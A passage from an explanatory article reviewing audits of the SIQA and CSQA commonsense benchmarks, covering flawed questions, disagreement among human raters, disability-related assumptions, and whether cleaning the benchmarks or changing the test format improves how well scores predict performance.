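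Models from developers other than OpenAI may be poorer substitutes for human raters. Before reading any arguments, people rated gold answers about 1.8 points higher than distractors on SIQA and 1.9 points higher on CSQA, calculated from averages in the follow-up by Palta and colleagues. The gaps were similar for the eight OpenAI models, at 1.7 and 2.1, but only 1.1 and 1.2 for the nine models from other developers, mostly because those models rated gold answers lower.

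Models were also easier to persuade that a badly worded option made sense. In one SIQA question, Quinn has moved house for a new job, and a distractor for what Quinn will want to do next is "reload his things". GPT-4o generated an argument that reloading could mean rearranging furniture and electronics in the new home. After people read it, their average rating fell by 1.2 points, while the average for both groups of models rose by a full point. Semantic mismatch like this was one of the two most common faults in the flagged questions, so raters who accept strained readings could miss many of them.

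In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used all 250 questions to study human label variation, meaning reasonable differences in how people label the same item. They argue that a model should reproduce the order in which people rank the options, because exact scores depend heavily on who the raters are. To support this, they compared the labels four groups had given to the same 15 items in another language task. The groups' exact proportions matched in 2.2% of comparisons, while their rankings matched in 43.3%.

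Chen and colleagues then tested whether a large model's reasoning could help a small model to predict people's judgements. They had DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, work through each question, and they extracted its statements for and against each option. Three small models then ranked and scored the options with or without these statements. The results for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, show a clear but limited gain from the statements in favour of the options:

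| Qwen2.5-7B compared with people | SIQA, without help | SIQA, with R1's supporting statements | CSQA, without help | CSQA, with R1's supporting statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in ranking (Kendall's tau) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Average error in rating (points) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, a tau of 0.65 means the model and people put about 82% of pairs in the same order. The average error of about 0.7 points is larger than the typical half-point gap between a flagged question's gold answer and its top-rated distractor, so this model's scores would be a poor basis for flagging questions. Comments from the human raters lowered tau to 0.40 on SIQA and 0.45 on CSQA, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the comments being few and vague.

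They also print R1's full reasoning about Ash. R1 considered both "relieved" and "accomplished" possible and described "proud" as similar to "accomplished" but more about personal pride. It then reasoned that Ash had probably worked hard for the retake, a detail that isn't in the scene, and chose "accomplished". R1 would be marked correct because this is the gold answer, but people had rated it lowest of the options.

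R1 chose the best of three options, while people rated each option alone, so the disagreement may come from the task rather than a difference in common sense. The question may also have been in R1's training data, since SIQA had been public for more than five years.

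## What other audits found, and whether cleaning helps

The 2024 study covered 250 questions and relied on small groups of raters to flag problems. Other researchers have examined the same two benchmarks by reading every question, applying rules for exam writers, or looking for assumptions about disability. The share of questions they marked ranges from about 15% to nearly all, mostly because they counted different things.

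### Reading every question

The largest manual audit of SIQA is *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* by Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025). Two researchers reviewed all 1,954 questions in the development set, from which Palta and colleagues drew their 125, and judged 576 (29.5%) to be flawed. Most of these, 361, had semantic flaws, meaning that the question attributed an action to the wrong person, confused the order of events or left several options equally plausible. Another 130 had pragmatic flaws, such as answers that don't fit how people normally behave, and 85 had structural flaws, such as duplicated questions and broken grammar.

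Mousavi and colleagues also mention the 2024 study and give a figure of about 6%. This is the share of SIQA's development set that Palta and colleagues sampled (125 of 1,954), not the mismatch rate, which was 22.4%.

That rate is similar to the 29.5%, but the two methods can disagree about any given question. Plausibility ratings can't detect a duplicate, and a reviewer has no reason to reject a clear question whose gold answer was rated below a distractor by chance. Mousavi and colleagues don't report how many of the 28 flagged SIQA questions are among their 576, but anyone with both sets of data could check. If the methods were unrelated, the expected number would be about eight. A count of 20 or more would be good evidence that they detect the same faults.

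The team then removed the 576 questions and compared five models' scores on the full set and on the remaining 1,378 questions. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two and could be off by about three points because the published scores are rounded.

| Accuracy (%) | Full set | Clean questions | Removed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 56 | 63 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71 | 80 | 49 |
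| GPT-4 | 81 | 90 | 59 |
| o1-preview | 80 | 92 | 51 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 71 | 79 | 52 |

GPT-4's results are close to those from 2024, when a slightly later version scored 89.9% on unflagged SIQA questions and 53.8% on flagged ones. But here too, some of the increase may come from how questions were selected for removal. Mousavi and colleagues used the models as "diagnostic tools", looking for faults where a model was inconsistent or lost a point despite sensible reasoning. The reviewers may therefore have rejected some questions partly because models had failed them. The team also doesn't report how often the two reviewers agreed.

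Even on the clean questions, the models' accuracy varied noticeably when GPT-4o reworded each one in five ways. The team checked only 15% of the rewordings by hand, so some of the variation could come from changes in meaning.

The same audit covered ToMi, a benchmark of computer-generated stories in which people move objects and others may not see it happen. The correct answer follows from the story, so an answer key can be plainly wrong, and the reviewers found 50 such errors in 600 questions. They have no comparable category for SIQA, where most of the faults make a gold answer contestable or the question unclear. A third benchmark, FauxPas-EAI, has 44 short stories, half of them about tactless remarks. Four of the stories had faults, and removing them changed no model's accuracy on individual questions by more than two points.

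### Rules for exam writers

Balepur and Rudinger later helped build a tool that replaces most of the human reading with language models. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) sampled up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks, including SIQA and CSQA. The tool checks for three problems. A question is contaminated if it appears online with its answer. It has a shortcut if models can find the answer from the options alone, without working out what the question was. It has a writing flaw if it breaks any of 19 rules that educators use for exams, such as making every distractor plausible and having only one right answer.

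Educators consider a question unacceptable if it breaks two or more of these rules. On SIQA, ten recent models averaged 97% on acceptable questions and 79% on unacceptable ones. On CSQA, the averages were 89% and 77%. Acceptable questions must be a small minority in both benchmarks, because the models' overall averages were only about one point above their averages on unacceptable questions.

This sounds far worse than 22.4%, but false alarms add up over 19 checks. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 10% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, 58% of perfect questions would appear to break at least two rules. The real false-alarm rate may not be far from 10%. The best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with a human expert on 82% of checks, and its published scores imply a false alarm in about 13% of the cases where the expert saw no violation. That test deliberately included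 many suspected flaws, which may have made it harder than ordinary use. The gap in accuracy suggests that the judges detect something real, but it doesn't show that nearly every SIQA question is defective.

The other two checks matter less for these benchmarks. The tool found shortcuts in 23% of SIQA questions, but models scored about 80% with or without them. On CSQA, models did slightly worse on the questions the tool found online (74% versus 78%). This is only weak evidence against memorised answers explaining high CSQA scores, because developers can also train on copies of a dataset that a web search won't find.

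One of the educators' 19 rules is to avoid "none of the above", but Palta and colleagues recommended in 2024 including an option such as "not applicable". Benchmark makers could follow both by offering the option while questions are being checked and leaving it out of the published test.

Balepur and colleagues also ran the tool on repaired benchmarks and found that repairs tend to introduce new faults. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag, which tests whether models can choose sensible endings to everyday scenes. Filtering cut the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches rose from 68% to 79%. When three language models rewrote flawed questions from another benchmark, about two-thirds of the rewritten questions still broke at least two rules, and more than half had a new error.

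### Whose common sense?

People can disagree even about well-written questions. In ComVE, a benchmark of short statements that are either sensible or absurd, five crowdworkers judged each of 2,000 sentences. They were unanimous on 1,249 and split three to two on 254. ChatGPT agreed with the majority on 95% of a sample of the unanimous sentences and 70% of a sample of the most divided sentences. Using the official answer key instead of the majority's labels raised its accuracy on the most divided sentences from 70% to 76% and lowered its accuracy on sentences with one dissenter from 90% to 86%. In a similar comparison of human test-takers on another benchmark, the choice of labels shifted some accuracy estimates by almost 10%.

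These effects are large for particular groups of sentences, but weighting ChatGPT's results by how common each group is gives an overall accuracy of about 90.6% with the crowd's labels and 90.4% with the official key. Disputed labels can therefore matter a great deal for individual questions while barely changing overall accuracy, at least when the errors go in both directions.

The most extensive evidence on how widely people share common sense comes from *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), which used judgements from 2,046 people on 4,407 individual statements, averaging 23 people per statement. Nearly 1,300 of the statements came from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, the sources behind CSQA and SIQA. Participants said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most other people would.

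The survey's measure combines the two answers. If a share *p* of people agree, consensus is 2 × |*p* − 0.5|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Awareness is the share who correctly predict the majority's view, and the score is the square root of their product. For example, 86% of people agreed that experience is imperative to run a country and 95% expected others to agree, for a score of 0.83.

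Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly divided the participants into two random halves and compared the halves' scores for every statement. The average correlation was only 0.60, partly because people differ in what they take for granted and partly because of chance, since each half had only 11 or 12 people per statement. The best of 35 language models correlated at 0.43 with the full human sample. People also shared more common sense about the physical world than about social life, which fits the 2024 finding of lower agreement on SIQA than on CSQA.

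All of these people lived in the United States, as did Palta's raters. The survey shows that common sense varies within one country, so it is risky to treat five graduates as representative even of Americans. It can't show how answers would differ in other countries.

Differences in daily life can make a gold answer unlikely for some people. In *Common Sense or Ableism?*, Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in samples of 300 questions from SIQA, CSQA and Physical IQA, a benchmark about everyday physical tasks. Five co-authors, some of whom have autism, long COVID or impaired vision, marked a question if its gold answer would be impossible or extremely unlikely for a person with one of these conditions. One CSQA question asks what a light breakfast before work would avoid, and the gold answer is "full stomach". For somebody with long COVID, which often causes digestive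 problems, "indigestion" may be a better answer.

In SIQA, 15.3% of the questions were marked by at least one annotator with the relevant disability, and in CSQA, 17.3% were. But the annotators rarely agreed: for any one disability, at most 2% of the questions in a benchmark were marked by both annotators. The questions behind the higher figures are best treated as candidates for discussion, especially since the annotators knew what they were looking for.

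The breakfast question never says that the person has long COVID, so its gold answer may still be the best guess about a stranger. The objection is that the question silently assumes a healthy person, which is close to what Palta and colleagues call ambiguity. Their method would find such a question only if enough raters thought of the other case, which is unlikely with five raters per option when most people don't share the experience.

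### Do cleaner questions make better predictions?

One way to judge whether cleaning a benchmark helps is to measure its criterion validity, which is how well its scores predict performance on other tasks that need the same ability. A driving theory test has criterion validity if people who score well on it also tend to drive well. If flawed questions hide real differences in common sense between models, removing them should improve a benchmark's predictions.

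Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They compared four commonsense benchmarks with revised versions, using the clean subset from Mousavi and colleagues as the revised SIQA. They then ran the models on eight other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm, tracking false beliefs and understanding indirect requests. The table shows the average rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on these tasks, where 1 would mean that the models always came in the same order.

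| Benchmark | Type of revision | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical IQA | Reworded | 0.379 | 0.373 |
| WinoGrande | Reworded | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| HellaSwag | Filtered | 0.340 | 0.335 |
| Social IQA | Filtered | 0.279 | 0.282 |

Filtering SIQA made almost no difference. A model's rank on SIQA differed from its rank on another task by an average of 6.28 places before filtering and 6.27 after. Rewording WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, was the only revision that changed the rankings much, and it made the predictions worse.

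The original benchmarks didn't predict much either. They best predicted performance on false beliefs and on a task about physically impossible stories. After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and scores on tests unrelated to common sense, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. With only 23 models, that analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

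The SIQA rankings unsurprisingly survived filtering, since the filtered version keeps about 70% of the original questions and both scores are therefore based largely on the same questions. Stronger models also did better on the removed questions, even though those were badly written. In the audit by Mousavi and colleagues, GPT-3 scored about 39% on them and GPT-4 about 59%, when guessing would give 33%.

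This weakens the case for filtering if the aim is to choose between models, but it matters less if the aim is to interpret a score, because rankings can stay the same while every score is too low. GPT-4's 81% on the full SIQA set seems to mean that it misjudges one social situation in five, while its 90% on the clean subset suggests one in ten.

Proponents of plausibility ratings could reasonably reply to Gevers and Daelemans that the filter in the experiment came from a manual audit, so nobody has yet tested whether removing questions flagged by plausibility ratings improves prediction. The models also ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and dated from 2022 to 2024. Large differences in ability could preserve their rankings even if flawed questions affected comparisons between similar models. Some of the other tasks were also very small. One had 31 items, so a score near 50% has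 a standard error of about nine percentage points, which would make any benefit from a better benchmark harder to detect.

Some evidence suggests that filtering can change the ranking of models with similar scores. When Balepur and colleagues removed questions with two or more writing flaws from all 12 benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third place to first among ten models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.927, compared with 0.986 when they removed the same number of questions at random. But they didn't test whether the new ranking predicts anything better.

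A fairer test of the plausibility criterion is affordable. At the 2024 study's price per judgement, five ratings for each option in SIQA's development set would cost about $4,700. Researchers could then rank similar, recent models with and without the flagged questions and check which ranking better predicts performance on larger tasks. They would also need a control in which the same number of questions is removed at random.

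### Changing the format

Rudinger has also argued for reforms beyond cleaning. In a 2025 position paper on multiple-choice testing, Balepur and colleagues, including Rudinger, conclude that the format is useful for testing objective facts and reading comprehension but poorly suited to subjective questions. They add that it is far more common in tests than in real use. In OpenAI's report on GPT-4, 71% of the tasks were multiple-choice, while they estimate that only about 7% of requests to ChatGPT asked it to evaluate or compare answers.

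They cite the plausibility study twice, once as evidence that a single gold answer is too rigid for questions on which people reasonably differ, and once as an example of faulty questions with more than one correct option. Better writing can fix the second problem but not the first. Rewording the question about Ash won't make everyone feel the same way after passing a retake, unless the scene also says what Ash was feeling.

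For subjective questions, Balepur and colleagues suggest asking models to explain their choices. A model that answered "relieved" and pointed out that Ash had feared a second failure could receive partial credit. This would reward reasoning that the answer key ignores, but someone would still have to judge the explanations. People could disagree about those judgments, though the disagreement would at least be more visible than it is in an answer key.

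The paper also proposes removing the options and having models write a short answer. This has become more urgent since *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reported that reasoning models sometimes score much higher with options than on open-ended versions of the same questions, and that harder distractors don't reliably close the gap. It also finds that the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made. Models' errors on flagged questions may therefore be hard to interpret, because a model may choose the same distractor as people without understanding the scene the same way.
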